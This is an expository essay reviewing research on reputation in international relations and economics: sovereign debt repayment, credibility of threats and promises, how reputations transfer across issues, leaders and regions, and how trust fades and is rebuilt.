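Foreign lenders have few legal means of making a government pay, so they must judge carefully whether it will. A lender that has doubts can charge more interest. Suppose it could earn 4% a year from a borrower that is certain to pay. If another borrower has a 1% chance of defaulting and paying nothing, the lender must charge it about 5% to earn as much on average, since 1.05 × 0.99 is roughly 1.04. If the chance of default is 10%, the rate rises to nearly 16%.

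Tomz, in *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), argues that lenders sort governments into types by watching when they pay. He gives them memorable names.

| Type | In good times | In bad times |
|---|---|---|
| Stalwart | Pays | Pays |
| Fair-weather payer | Pays | Defaults |
| Lemon | Often defaults | Defaults |

Lenders learn most when a government does something they did not expect. A default during a worldwide slump hardly hurts a government already considered a fair-weather payer, one that pays only in good times. The same default would shock investors who had thought the government was a stalwart, one that pays even in bad times. A default during a boom suggests that the government is a lemon, one that may default even in good times. In the 1930s, when most Latin American governments defaulted, Argentina's national government kept paying its foreign bonds. On Tomz's theory,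 this should have raised its standing far more than ten years of payments in the prosperous 1920s.

A new borrower has no record, so lenders charge it extra interest in case it turns out to be a bad payer. If it keeps paying, they come to think this less likely, and the extra charge shrinks. The early history of American borrowing fits this pattern. In 1782, before the War of Independence had ended, John Adams persuaded Amsterdam bankers to lend the United States five million guilders at 5%. By 1792 the country was borrowing there at 4%. It had kept up its payments to the Dutch throughout, partly with money from new Dutch loans, although it had stopped paying the French government in the 1780s.

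The record doesn't fully explain the lower rate. Between the two loans, the United States adopted a constitution that let the federal government collect taxes, so lenders had more reason to believe it was able to pay, as well as willing. Tomz therefore uses a much wider range of evidence, from eighteenth-century Amsterdam to recent bond yields, to argue that reputation explains repayment better than other explanations do. One of these is that governments pay because they fear creditors' gunboats, which he tests with data on military disputes.

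Alliance partners seem to make similar allowances. *How International Reputation Matters* (LeVeck and Narang, 2017) found that a violation counts less against a state in hard times than in easier ones.

Kehoe and Cole (1997), in *Reviving Reputation Models of International Debt*, explain that, in theory, the wish to borrow again won't make a government repay if it can save abroad whatever its record. A government that borrows after bad harvests and repays after good ones could default after a good harvest and put the repayment money in a foreign bank. After the next bad harvest, it could draw on those savings instead of borrowing from the lenders it had cheated. It would lose the benefit of their trust only briefly, which isn't enough to make repayment worthwhile.

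Kehoe and Cole answer that governments depend on trust in many relationships at once. If a default also makes foreign investors or trading partners wary, savings won't make up for the loss. But this defends the reputational explanation only if people in those other relationships judge the government by its record on debt, and they may not.

### Telling the truth to be believed later

Governments also tell each other which issues they would fight over, and such claims are easy to make. Anne Sartori argues in *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005) that they can still be believable, because a state caught bluffing finds it harder to convince others the next time. States therefore have a reason to admit that they won't fight over a minor issue, so that others believe them when an important one comes up.

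Suppose a government could bluff over fishing rights worth 10 to it, with a 60% chance of success. The bluff would gain it 6 on average. There is a 40% chance that the other side calls the bluff, in which case nobody will believe the government in its next serious dispute. That dispute has a 30% chance of arising, and a believable warning would then save the government 100. The expected loss from bluffing is 0.4 × 0.3 × 100, or 12, so the government does better not to bluff. If the warning would save it only 40, the expected loss would be 4.8 and the government would do better to bluff.

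Sartori's argument implies that governments need not stand firm in every dispute. A government that concedes a small dispute without having threatened anyone may look less resolved, but it hasn't lied. It would lose its reputation for honesty if it made a threat and then conceded.

Sartori uses this argument to explain why China failed to deter the United States in Korea. In early October 1950 Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, told the Indian ambassador that China would intervene if American troops crossed the 38th parallel, the line that had divided North and South Korea. The Americans crossed it, and Chinese forces attacked within weeks. China had threatened repeatedly that year to take Taiwan and had not done so, and she argues that this made its warning about Korea easier to dismiss. But American officials had other reasons to dismiss the warning, since they thought China was too weak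 to fight them and distrusted the ambassador who passed it on. China had also given up its plan to invade Taiwan after Truman sent the Seventh Fleet, so its earlier threats may have been sincere even if they looked like bluffs.

### Whether strength makes promises of restraint harder to believe

Allies and lenders can refuse to deal with a state whose promises they distrust. The target of a threat doesn't have that option, but it can refuse to give in if it expects more demands afterwards. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue that a coercer's strength makes its threats more believable but its assurances that it won't demand more less so, because a strong state can easily return with another demand. The first concession may even make the coercer stronger, as happened when Czechoslovakia gave up the Sudetenland to Germany after Munich and lost most of its border fortifications.

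Their survey experiment asked Americans about a dispute over islands that Japan controls as the Senkakus and China claims as the Diaoyus. In the scenario, China made a threat and promised peace if the United States conceded. Learning that China had broken commitments in a different dispute lowered participants' belief in its promise by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. The researchers found no sign that this effect depended on how powerful China was, so a bad record seems to hurt strong and weak states alike.

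In this experiment, the China with a bad record had also behaved more aggressively in the past, so participants may have been reacting to the aggression rather than to the broken commitments. A later experiment separated the two. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read about a massive military build-up in the 2030s by either China or Japan. Half of them also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment, which was to a peaceful rise for China and to military restraint for Japan. The arms were the same whether or not participants read about the commitment. The experiment was preregistered, meaning that its hypotheses and main measures were recorded before data collection.

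Participants rated from 1 to 4 how likely they would be to believe the country's future commitments. Mentioning the broken commitment lowered China's rating by 0.40 points and Japan's by 0.16, from 3.07 to 2.91. The share of people likely to believe the country fell by 18 percentage points for China and by 5 for Japan, though the fall for Japan narrowly missed statistical significance. The drop was significantly larger for China on both measures. Americans may have minded Japan's breach less because a better-armed Japan helps them against China. That explanation fits Henry's view that people judge promises partly by their own interests, although breaking its word still lowered Japan's rating.

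The penalty was also narrow. Hearing about the breach did not make people significantly less willing to work with either government on shared concerns, so people can evidently put little trust in a government's promises on arms and still want to cooperate with it on other issues. The news did lower trust in both governments and support for Japan's new policy, but not support for China's or trust in either country's citizens. On these wider measures, China suffered no more than Japan.

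Governments that fear a promise-breaker may respond in ways that such surveys don't measure. Blandford argues that violating a security commitment can push other states to arm themselves, form alliances against the violator and withhold informal help. These reactions may hurt the violator more than losing a future treaty would. But it is hard to separate the effect of breaking a promise from the effect of the act that broke it. States would probably have armed against Germany in 1939 even if Hitler had never signed anything at Munich, though his breach made it easier for them to agree that he was dangerous.

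### When a good record is worth what it costs

The promise-keeping condition from the repeated game applies most directly to borrowers, since a government that needs a new loan every few years has something to lose each time it misses a payment. A state that wants one ally for one war has much less to lose by breaking its promise. A state may also have little to fear if nobody can tell whether it broke its promise, and a broken treaty can be much harder to identify than a missed bond payment. The Americans' 1954 treaty with Chiang's government covered Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores, but they worded it so that they could decide later whether an attack on Quemoy counted as the start of an attack on Taiwan. If they had then stood aside, Chiang would have called it a betrayal, and they could have pointed to the text in their defense.

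A partner also needs an alternative before it can leave an ally it distrusts. Kimball and Alatassi cite Brett Ashley Leeds's finding that major powers are likely to break commitments to minor powers, while minor powers usually keep theirs to major ones. A small state that loses faith in its protector often has no other to turn to. Japan was in this position in 1955. The United States could use its bases there for a war over Taiwan without asking, so the Japanese government could complain but could not keep out of such a war by refusing permission. Japan renegotiated the alliance, and the 1960 treaty sharply reduced American freedom to use the bases this way.

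## How far a reputation carries to other issues, leaders and regions

Much of the evidence suggests that observers rely more on behaviour in one setting to predict behaviour in another when the two settings are more alike. Filipinos, for example, had more reason than the British to see Quemoy as a warning, because the Philippines, like Taiwan, lay close to China and relied on American forces from across the Pacific. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo likewise found that yielding over territory predicted new territorial challenges far better than yielding over anything else did.

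Goldfien and colleagues collect several suggestions about which similarities between settings help a reputation carry over. The political scientist Robert Jervis pointed to similar situations and similar costs of standing firm. Paul Huth found more evidence of reputations between the same two states, or within one region, than worldwide. Mark Crescenzi argued that a state learns more from how another government treated a third state if it resembles that third state, as Taiwan resembled the Philippines. Mercer started from the same idea but argued that crises differ too much for a reputation to carry from one to the next.

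Daryl Press argued that if credibility carried over only between identical cases, a government would almost never gain enough by defending it, because identical cases hardly exist. This is a good argument against fighting for reputation if credibility carries over either fully or not at all. It is weaker if credibility carries over less as cases become less alike, because a government could then gain a little in many roughly similar disputes. But people can use similarity to explain almost any outcome, because they can usually find a resemblance or a difference afterward. To test the idea, researchers have to say in advance which resemblances should matter.

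### From home to abroad

In August 1981 President Ronald Reagan fired 11,345 striking air traffic controllers. The decision hurt him politically, because the public sympathised with the controllers and disliked the reduction in flights. Richard Allen, his national security adviser, called it Reagan's first foreign policy decision. An aide to Tip O'Neill, the Democratic Speaker of the House, reported that the firings impressed Soviet officials O'Neill met in Moscow.

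Goldfien and colleagues argue that whether foreigners should learn anything from a choice like this depends partly on cost similarity, meaning how closely the costs of standing firm at home resemble those of war. A leader who orders police to fire on protesters accepts deaths, as a leader at war does. A leader who refuses to compromise on a bill risks only failure and public anger, which are also costs of war but not the main ones.

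In the model, cost similarity is the probability that a leader is as sensitive to costs at home as in a foreign crisis. Suppose a rival government thinks there is a 50% chance that a leader would fight. If it were sure that the leader was equally sensitive to costs in both settings, seeing the leader stand firm at home would raise its estimate to 80%. If it thinks there is only a 50% chance of that, its estimate should rise half as far, to 65%.

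The other condition is salience, or how much the leader cares about the domestic outcome compared with foreign policy. It matters because leaders sometimes stand firm only to impress others. Suppose that looking tough is worth 10 to a leader because it deters a later challenge. In an ordinary foreign crisis, a leader who expected to lose 4 by fighting would fight anyway, and observers could not distinguish this leader from one who really wanted to fight. Now suppose that the leader cares five times as much about a dispute at home. The loss of 4 becomes a loss of 20, which outweighs the 10 gained by looking tough abroad. Leaders who stand firm in that dispute are therefore more likely to be revealing how they really weigh gains and losses.

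President Obama let the federal government shut down in October 2013 rather than make budget concessions. Goldfien and colleagues suspect that he was thinking far more about the consequences at home than about his reputation abroad. If so, the shutdown would be good evidence of how much harm he would tolerate. Only weeks earlier, he had called off air strikes on Syria, so a foreign government trying to judge his resolve had recent evidence both for and against it.

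In the model, a domestic choice affects a leader's reputation abroad only if cost similarity and salience each exceed a minimum. Above those minimums, more of one can make up for less of the other. A domestic choice could in principle reveal even more about a leader than an earlier foreign crisis, because leaders have a stronger incentive to posture in a crisis.

The researchers tested this in June 2021 on 1,878 people, using a conjoint design like the one Kertzer and colleagues used to study countries. Participants read about Arcadia, a fictional autocracy in a dispute with the United States over a sea route. They then saw five descriptions of an Arcadian leader, each covering four choices at home and one in an earlier international crisis. The researchers randomly varied whether the leader had stood firm or backed down each time. Participants said how likely the leader was to send the navy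 if the Americans imposed a blockade. The researchers had classified the domestic choices by cost similarity and salience before collecting the data.

| What the leader had done | Expected cost similarity and salience | Increase in the share who thought force likely |
|---|---|---|
| Fought in an earlier international crisis | Basis for comparison | 26 points |
| Used force against protesters | High | 24 points |
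| Took power in a coup | High | 11 points |
| Refused to compromise on health care | Moderate | 7 points |
| Gave a mildly controversial speech | Low | About 2 points |

The order fits the theory, and the difference between repression and the earlier crisis was small enough to be due to chance. The effects of repression, the coup and hard bargaining added up to 42 points, well above the effect of the crisis. This matters because most leaders face such choices much more often than crises. Since the Second World War, the average country has had an international crisis about once every 11 years, while the average leader has to respond to a protest every 1.4 years.

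A follow-up in January 2022, which asked 486 people about a future Chinese leader in a dispute over the South China Sea, gave weaker results. Repressing protests again made people expect force, but the effect was only about two-thirds as large as that of an earlier crisis on the same yes-or-no measure, and about 80% as large on the full six-point scale. The speech had no detectable effect. The researchers suggest that the context of a domestic choice determines whether it matters as much as a crisis.

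The follow-up also varied how the leader responded to a terrorist attack. Participants expected more firmness abroad from a leader who had ordered a lawful police operation than from one who had given in to the terrorists' demands, and still more from one who had told police to burn down a village. Because the attack was about equally important to the leader in each case, the researchers interpret the extra effect of the burning as evidence for cost similarity.

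But the burning also shows that the leader is cruel, and participants may have expected a cruel leader to be aggressive. Killing villagers harms other people rather than the leader, so it may show a willingness to inflict violence, which Pfundstein Chamberlain separates from a willingness to accept losses. Goldfien and colleagues themselves conclude that a lack of ethics adds to the impression of resolve. Reagan's case is better evidence for their theory on this point than the repression results, because he accepted political damage to himself and killed nobody.

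### From leader to country

If a reputation belonged entirely to a leader, voters could get rid of a bad reputation by replacing that leader. In 1956, when the new Soviet leaders were denouncing Stalin, American officials wondered whether Moscow was trying something similar, hoping to become respectable abroad by breaking with its past.

Renshon, Dafoe and Huth argue in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* that a reputation should attach to whoever has the most influence over the decision. If one person decides everything, a change of leader should make the old record much less useful. If a parliament, party or bureaucracy limits what the leader can do, the record should stay useful after the leader leaves. A leader's influence can also differ by issue. Leaders of democracies usually have more control over national security than over monetary policy, so an election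 should unsettle expectations about military threats more than expectations about inflation.

In August 2014 the researchers asked 1,804 Americans online about a territorial dispute between countries A and B. They randomly varied four facts: whether A had stood firm or backed down in earlier disputes with B, whether A had the same leader during those disputes, whether A's leader had complete or very little control over foreign policy, and which country was stronger. Participants then estimated the chance that A would back down this time.

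They put the chance of A standing firm at 80% if it had done so before and 35% if it had backed down, a difference of 45 percentage points. Relative military power did not noticeably change the effect. When A's leader had complete control, past firmness raised estimates by 51 points if the same leader had handled the earlier disputes and by 28 points if a different leader had, so more than half of the effect remained when the leader changed. Having the same leader added about 23 points in this case, compared with 16 when the leader had very little control.

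A study in February 2015 replaced the abstract countries with the United States and Iran in a detailed scenario based on a war game at the Brookings Institution. Past firmness raised the estimated chance that Iran would stand firm from 32% to 66%. Having the same leader added 11 points when the leader had a lot of influence and 5 when the leader had little. The pattern was the same as in the abstract scenario, but the leader mattered less, perhaps because Americans already had strong views about Iran as a country.

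In both studies, leaders acquired some reputation for decisions they had hardly influenced. A careful observer would give such leaders little credit or blame. The participants seem to have made the same error as the students who judged the assigned essays about Castro.

A country's reputation can also outlast its leaders when new leaders resemble old ones. Renshon and colleagues note that leaders who come from the same schools or cultural group may hold similar views, so a predecessor's record is a useful guide to how a new leader will act, even if each leader has complete control over policy. This resemblance could exist in a dictatorship whose ruling party promotes its own officials. A predecessor's record should matter less in a democracy where power passes between parties with opposed foreign policies.

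*How Contextual Factors Influence Leader-Specific Reputations*, a chapter of Danielle Lupton's book, reports a survey experiment in which the state's reputation affected how people judged a new leader's resolve, but the previous leader's actions did not. The only other background factor with a consistent effect was how much the state cared about the issue in dispute. The effects of both combined with those of what the new leader later said and did.

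This seems to conflict with the findings of Renshon and colleagues, whose participants drew strong conclusions from disputes handled by a previous leader. But Lupton's participants learned how the new leader spoke and behaved, whereas Renshon's were given only the earlier disputes and a few facts about power and influence. People may also react differently to the same retreat depending on whether it is described as the country's or a former president's.

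Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that a leader's departure did little to lower the risk of new challenges, which also suggests that much of a reputation stays with the country. A new leader therefore probably inherits a bad reputation at first, but can change it by acting differently.

### From region to region

After Kabul fell in August 2021, many American politicians said that allies in Asia would stop trusting the United States. D. G. Kim, Joshua Byun and Jiyoung Ko tested this in early 2022 with surveys in the United States, South Korea and China. They reminded some participants of the U.S. withdrawal from Afghanistan and compared their answers with those of participants who got no reminder (summarised in Good Authority's *Did the U.S. withdrawal from Afghanistan harm U.S. credibility?*, 2023).

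Americans who got the reminder expected foreigners, including South Koreans, to have less confidence in American military support. The effect was small but statistically detectable. South Koreans and Chinese who got the reminder were no less confident than anyone else that the United States would defend its allies. Those who also read that the withdrawal might let Washington move military resources to East Asia became more confident.

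So Americans expected damage to their country's credibility that the foreigners in question did not report. John Foster Dulles had made a similar mistake over Quemoy. A government that relies on its own sense of what foreigners think may go to great lengths to prevent a loss of trust that would not have happened anyway.

But the experiment measured the effect of a reminder, which may differ from the effect of the withdrawal itself. South Koreans had seen the pictures from Kabul six months earlier, so any loss of confidence then would have affected both groups, and a reminder would not have revealed it. The result on military resources is also not very surprising, since people who learn that more forces may be coming to their region have a reason to expect better protection. It still shows that people can draw conclusions about an ally's ability from an event that politicians treat as a test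 of its will.

Myrick and Marble (2026), in *Foreign Policy Failures and Global Attitudes Towards Great Powers*, avoid the problem with reminders by using Gallup surveys that were already under way in 24 countries when Kabul fell. They compared people surveyed in the 30 days before the fall with people surveyed in the 30 days after, 17,258 in all. Approval of American leadership fell by 4.7 percentage points in their preferred estimate, which allows for existing trends and differences between countries. For comparison, approval had risen by about 12 points when Joe Biden replaced Donald Trump that January. Approval of Russian and Chinese leadership did not rise to match the American loss.

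These results are compatible with the South Korean ones because the two studies measured different things. Gallup asked whether people approved of American leaders' performance, and someone can think they handled an evacuation terribly without expecting them to abandon South Korea. Myrick and Marble also point out that foreigners had known for more than a year that the Americans planned to leave, but were surprised by how quickly the Taliban took over and how chaotic the departure was. The fall in approval may reflect doubts about competence more than about reliability. The studies also covered different countries. Gallup's sample included neither South Korea nor China, and only three NATO members: Lithuania, North Macedonia and Turkey.

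American leaders stayed in the Vietnam War largely to reassure allied governments. Ronald Krebs and Jennifer Spindel, writing for Good Authority in 2021, describe their study of those governments' official statements, private conversations and declassified documents. They found that the war made allies outside the region more nervous, because these allies saw the United States wasting resources that it might need to defend them and feared that Americans would not tolerate another war. These allies welcomed the eventual withdrawal.

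Krebs and Spindel add that as European allies lost confidence in the United States during the Vietnam War, they built up their own forces, and West Germany began to approach the Soviet Union. Both changes also had other causes. For example, West German leaders wanted better relations with East Germany, and would have had to deal with Moscow to get them even without the war.

Unlike South Vietnam, a European government in 1970 had a formal alliance with the United States, a stable state and a central place in American strategy. This helps explain why it could see the American departure as good news. Afghanistan, like South Vietnam, was not a formal American ally, while South Korea is. We therefore can't infer from these findings how Taiwan, which has American support but no treaty, would interpret the abandonment of another partner without one. Good Authority raises the same question about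 Taiwan and Ukraine, and suggests that partners closer to Afghanistan, such as India, may also have learned different lessons.

### From threats to promises

An actor that carries out its threats might also gain a reputation for keeping its promises, since both involve doing what it said it would do. But they call for different sacrifices, because the actor has to carry out a threat when the other side defies it and keep a promise when the other side complies. Someone who enjoys a fight may carry out threats easily but find it hard to keep promises.

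In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers studied these questions in laboratory experiments with small stakes. In *Effects of credibility and magnitude of punishment on compliance to threats* (1969), Horai and Tedeschi had 90 undergraduates play a game for points with a simulated partner. The partner threatened to take away 5, 10 or 20 points if they disobeyed, and carried out the threat 10%, 50% or 90% of the time. Students complied more when the partner carried out its threats more often, and when they stood to lose 20 points rather than 5 or 10.

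Horai and Tedeschi did not find that credibility mattered more when the penalty was larger, as it should have if the students had worked out their average losses. Raising the chance of punishment from 10% to 90% adds 4 points to the average loss if the penalty is 5 points, but 16 if it is 20. The students may have cared about whether the partner's word was reliable, whatever the size of the penalty. But with about ten students for each combination of credibility and penalty, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

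In a laboratory experiment published in 1974, Madeline Heilman studied whether credibility transfers between threats and promises. Participants complied with promises more readily when the person making them had high credibility. Together with the results on threats, this suggests that a record of following through makes both threats and promises more persuasive.

Players in such a game know very little about their partner beyond whether it does what it says. Governments reveal much more about their aims when they carry out threats, as Hitler's neighbours learned. Carrying out threats may therefore do most to make an actor's promises believable when others already think its aims are limited. If they fear it wants everything they have, each threat it carries out could make its assurances harder to believe.

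### Whether officials reason like survey participants

Most of the experiments on whether reputations carry over used members of the public, whereas the Soviet officials judging Reagan knew more and had more at stake. Renshon and colleagues expect officials to pay closer attention than the public to who really makes decisions. They also say that officials may know so much about a country that its past behaviour adds little to their judgement of it.

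Joshua Kertzer compared officials or other elites with members of the public on 162 effects from 48 pairs of experiments. Goldfien and colleagues report that the two groups' effects were statistically indistinguishable 88% of the time. This is encouraging, but samples of officials are usually small, so some real differences could have gone undetected. Many of the differences he found came from experiments in which elites and the public had to guess what the other group believed or would do, and guessing what others think is also a large part of diplomacy.

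A bigger difficulty is that experimenters give participants the relevant facts. Renshon and colleagues even paid participants in their first study a 40-cent bonus for remembering those facts, and 82% recalled all four correctly. Experiments can therefore show that people draw lessons from a record when they are given it, but not how often officials remember it or look for it.

For this reason, we can be more confident about the direction of the effects than about their size. Renshon and colleagues say much the same of their own results, though they suspect that the real effects are larger because officials have more at stake. But we can't infer how many governments would change their plans from a 24-point change in how likely participants think a leader is to use force. Soviet officials may well have been impressed when Reagan fired the air traffic controllers, but to show that it mattered,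 a historian would have to find something they did differently because of it.

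## How reputations fade and how they are repaired

A reputation can fade because officials forget an old crisis or took office after it. It can also fade because the actor changes, as when a company gets new owners and its past conduct no longer predicts its behavior well. And if observers see only results, which depend partly on luck, a trusted actor can cheat a little without anyone being sure until the bad results add up. An actor with a bad reputation can therefore wait if its audience forgets quickly, but if it has changed, it has to convince people of that.

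### Cheating when observers can't be sure

In the chain-store game, every rival sees whether the monopolist fought. A builder's customers are less sure whether the builder was careful, because careful work sometimes leaks and careless work often doesn't. Economists call this imperfect monitoring. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that an opportunist can't keep a false reputation forever under these conditions.

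They illustrate the problem with a game whose players we can think of as a firm and a series of customers who each buy once.

| | Customer trusts the firm | Customer doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | Firm gets 2, customer gets 3 | Firm gets 0, customer gets 2 |
| Firm cuts corners | Firm gets 3, customer gets 0 | Firm gets 1, customer gets 1 |

The firm's payoff is 1 higher if it cuts corners, whatever the customer does. The customer is better off trusting the firm only if there is at least a 50% chance it will be careful. Customers see how earlier jobs turned out but not how careful the firm was, and they think the firm might be a committed type that is always careful.

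Suppose they expected an opportunist to be careful every time too. They would then put any bad result down to luck, since both types would be equally likely to produce it, and would go on treating the firm as before. But in that case the opportunist would lose nothing by cutting corners, so it would cut them. It must therefore cheat at least some of the time, which makes its results worse on average than a committed firm's. Given enough jobs, customers notice the difference, and their belief that the opportunist is committed falls towards zero. (This version of the argument assumes that customers respond only to the firm's current reputation, but the full proof doesn't need that assumption.)

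The opportunist lets this happen because each lapse does little damage to its reputation. Suppose careful work turns out well 90% of the time and careless work 60%. Customers expect an opportunist always to be careless, and they are 99% sure this firm is committed. One bad result lowers their belief only to 96%. But if the firm is careless on 15 jobs, it can expect about 6 to go badly, which would lower their belief from 99% to about 48%.

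However, the theorem puts no limit on how long this takes. If the opportunist cuts corners on only one job in ten, and customers know that opportunists do this, it takes about 1,000 jobs for customers to become that doubtful. A false reputation could therefore easily last longer than the people who rely on it.

Clearer evidence can make a false reputation last longer. If customers could see every choice a firm made, one lapse would expose it, so it might never cheat and never lose its reputation. Customers would be wrong about what kind of firm it was, but they would get careful work. The theorem also covers only promises that the actor would rather break when the time comes to keep them, since a reputation for doing what suits the actor anyway can last.

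This is consistent with Fudenberg and Levine's result that a patient player earns nearly as much as if it had bound itself in advance. They measured the player's payoff from the start of the game, when its reputation still works, whereas Cripps and colleagues examined what happens much later. In Cripps and colleagues' model, a firm that really is committed also does better, since customers' belief in it rises on average despite occasional setbacks from bad luck.

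### When the actor may have changed

Cripps and colleagues conclude that a theory of lasting reputations must include a source of new doubt about the actor's type. New owners or leaders create such doubt. Suppose a firm has a 10% chance of changing hands each year, and half of all new owners are committed. If customers were 99% sure that the firm was committed and then heard nothing about it for ten years, they should now be only 67% sure. If they had instead been certain that it was an opportunist, they should now see a 33% chance that it is committed.

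In this example, good and bad reputations both drift back towards the average even though observers forget nothing. An actor with a bad record can speed up its recovery by making the change visible, for instance by dismissing the managers responsible. But an opportunist can dismiss managers too, so observers have to check whether the change affects who makes the decisions and what those people gain from breaking their word.

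### Short records

*Limited records and reputation bubbles* (Liu and Skrzypacz, 2014) studies a market where new customers see only the last few periods of a long-lived firm's behaviour. Suppose they can see three years back, and a firm cheats in 2020. By 2024 its visible record is clean, so new customers can't tell it from a firm that has never cheated, and the firm can profitably cheat them.

Customers in 2022 and 2023 can still see the cheating and know that the firm is an opportunist. In the model, they still trust it a little more with each clean year, because the closer the firm is to a clean record, the more it has to lose by cheating and starting again. Liu and Skrzypacz call this a reputation bubble. These customers benefit from the firm's good behaviour while it rebuilds its record, at the expense of later customers who see only the clean years.

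The firm's type never changes in this model, so a recovery in trust does not show that the firm has reformed. A longer record would make each cycle slower and so less profitable. Real records vary widely in length, and people choose how far back to look. Argentina's foreign minister was still drawing lessons from Suez 26 years later. A record is also less useful if the actor can delete parts of it, since an absence of complaints may then mean only that the actor removed them.

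### Why bad news moves trust more than good news

Many people believe that trust is slow to build and quick to collapse. *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993) supported this with a survey about a fictitious nuclear power plant. People read 45 hypothetical news events and rated how much each one, considered on its own, would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers.

*A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) describes a reanalysis of all the answers. On a scale from −7 to +7, harmful events lowered trust by 4.73 points on average and helpful ones raised it by 3.07, so harmful events had about one and a half times the effect. Falsified records and employees drunk on the job did some of the worst damage. Giving a local board the authority to close the plant raised trust most, while a year without problems raised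 it very little.

Some of Slovic's good and bad events are direct opposites, such as good and poor record keeping, but overall the two sets aren't equally surprising. People expect a nuclear plant to get through a year without problems, so learning that it did is weak evidence of good management, whereas they don't expect managers to falsify records. Part of the asymmetry may therefore come from sound inference, since anyone who follows Bayes' rule will react more strongly to whichever kind of news they expect less.

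The easy test from the earlier example, which committed firms pass 95% of the time and opportunists 90%, shows why. For an observer who starts out 50% sure that a firm is committed, a pass has a 92.5% chance and would raise that belief by about 1.35 points, while a failure has a 7.5% chance and would lower it by about 16.7 points. Multiplying each change by its probability gives 1.25 points in both directions. The two must cancel out, because an observer who expected their belief to fall on average should already have lowered it. A failure therefore changes the observer's belief about twelve times as much as a pass does, even though the observer is unbiased.

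But bias also seems to play a part. Eiser and White report a follow-up in which people read about the same 12 events, half good and half bad, in either the nuclear or the pharmaceutical industry. Bad news had more effect for the nuclear industry, while good news had more effect for the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed less negatively.

*Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) reports a British survey of 396 people about genetically modified food. People with clear views for or against it interpreted events in line with those views. Those in the middle reacted more to bad news than to good news.

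Simple Bayesian learning doesn't explain why prior views matter in this way. Someone who distrusts an industry expects bad news from it, so good news should surprise them more than it would a supporter, and change their opinion more. They may discount good news because they suspect it is untrue or just public relations, which could be reasonable, or because they are protecting an opinion they already hold. The results for undecided people fit sound inference better, but also fit a general tendency to pay more attention to bad news.

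Strong prior views can protect a reputation as well as damage it. Eiser and two colleagues surveyed people living about 16 kilometres from a British nuclear plant shortly before the Chernobyl accident in 1986, and surveyed the same people again afterwards. Opposition to nuclear power had grown only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones well.

An actor trying to recover trust may also do better with policies than with isolated good deeds. In another small study that Eiser and White describe, a good policy at a nuclear plant raised trust by 1.69 points on a scale from −3 to +3, while a single good event raised it by 0.83. A bad policy lowered it by 1.68. Policies may have had more effect than single events because people see them as covering many future decisions. But participants took it as given that the plant had adopted the policy, and someone with reason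 to distrust the managers might treat the announcement of a policy as another promise.

### Apologising or denying

An apology confirms that the actor did wrong but suggests that it will behave differently. A denial may persuade people that nothing happened, but it gives them no reason to expect a change. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) argued in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* that the better response depends on the accusation. They reasoned that admitting dishonesty does more harm than admitting a mistake, because one dishonest act counts against a person far more than one mistake does.

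In one experiment, 200 students watched a filmed interview with an accountant applying for a job. The interviewer had heard that she filed a tax return understating a client's capital gains. In one version the accusation was that she had misunderstood the tax rules, and in another that she had done it on purpose. She either apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics. In a pilot study with 71 other students, the accusation alone had lowered trust.

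Students judged her integrity more favourably when she denied deliberate wrongdoing than when she apologised for it. Apologising generally worked better when she was accused of a mistake. The same pattern was much weaker in how willing they were to hire her and how much responsibility they would give her. The reported coefficients imply that the match between accusation and response explained about 19% of the variation in ratings of her integrity, but only 4% for hiring and 2% for responsibilities. The match had no detectable effect on ratings of her competence or on a general measure of willingness to take risks with her. Her choice of response seems to have changed what students thought of her more than how they would treat her.

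In a second study, participants later learned whether the accused person was guilty. Trust recovered better if she had apologised and was then shown to be guilty, or had denied the accusation and was then cleared. A guilty person who denies the accusation is therefore gambling that she won't be found out. Suppose a denial leaves trust 2 points higher than an apology would if nobody finds out, and 3 points lower if somebody does. Denial then leaves more trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 40%. Observers who understand this should give little weight to denials from anyone who is unlikely to be found out.

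Fuoli and colleagues (2017) note that crisis communication specialists have generally advised companies to apologise, while experiments on trust between individuals have repeatedly found that denial works better against accusations of deliberate abuse. Most of the experiments they cite come from Kim, Ferrin and their co-authors, so the agreement among the results is weaker evidence than if separate teams had produced them. Public commitments leave less room for denial, because anyone can compare the text with what happened. An actor that breaks one will more often dispute what it promised or why it acted than deny breaking it, as the vague American wording on Quemoy would have allowed.

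### Good conduct after a broken promise

*Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) tested whether good behaviour can restore trust after an apology or a promise. Participants played several rounds of a game with what they thought was the same partner, whose choices the researchers had fixed in advance. In each round they received $6, which they could keep or pass to the partner. If they passed it, the money tripled to $18 and the partner decided how much to give back. The partner returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later one. Someone who cared only about money would pass the $6 only if they thought the chance of getting $9 back was at least two-thirds.

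Before the first two rounds, half the participants also received messages in which the partner said they would return a substantial amount. After the second round, some received a promise of cooperation, an apology, or both. The apology began "I really screwed up, I shouldn't have done that" and included no explanation or offer of repayment.

Participants who had lost money but received no false messages regained trust once they saw the partner behave well consistently, and a promise to change sped up the recovery. Participants who had received false messages never fully regained trust, even after a promise, an apology and a run of good behaviour, and the promise did less to speed up their recovery. Knowledge at Wharton quotes Schweitzer as saying that he and his colleagues had expected trust to break like glass, but that this "isn't true."

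The partner was equally selfish in both groups, so the lasting harm came from the false messages, which were promises about the next round. This is good evidence that breaking one's word can do more lasting harm than bad behaviour alone. But the partner broke two promises in a row at the start, which looks much more like lying than like a change of mind. A government that kept its word for years and then found a commitment too burdensome might recover more easily. The experiment also had too few rounds to show whether deceived people would eventually have forgiven the partner.

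The experiment probably makes recovery look too easy, because participants learned how the partner had behaved in every round, even when they had kept their money. Outside the laboratory, people who stop dealing with someone often stop learning how that person behaves. Eiser and White cite evidence that distrustful people avoid others and so miss chances to revise their opinion. An actor may therefore need someone to take a risk on it before it can show that it has reformed.

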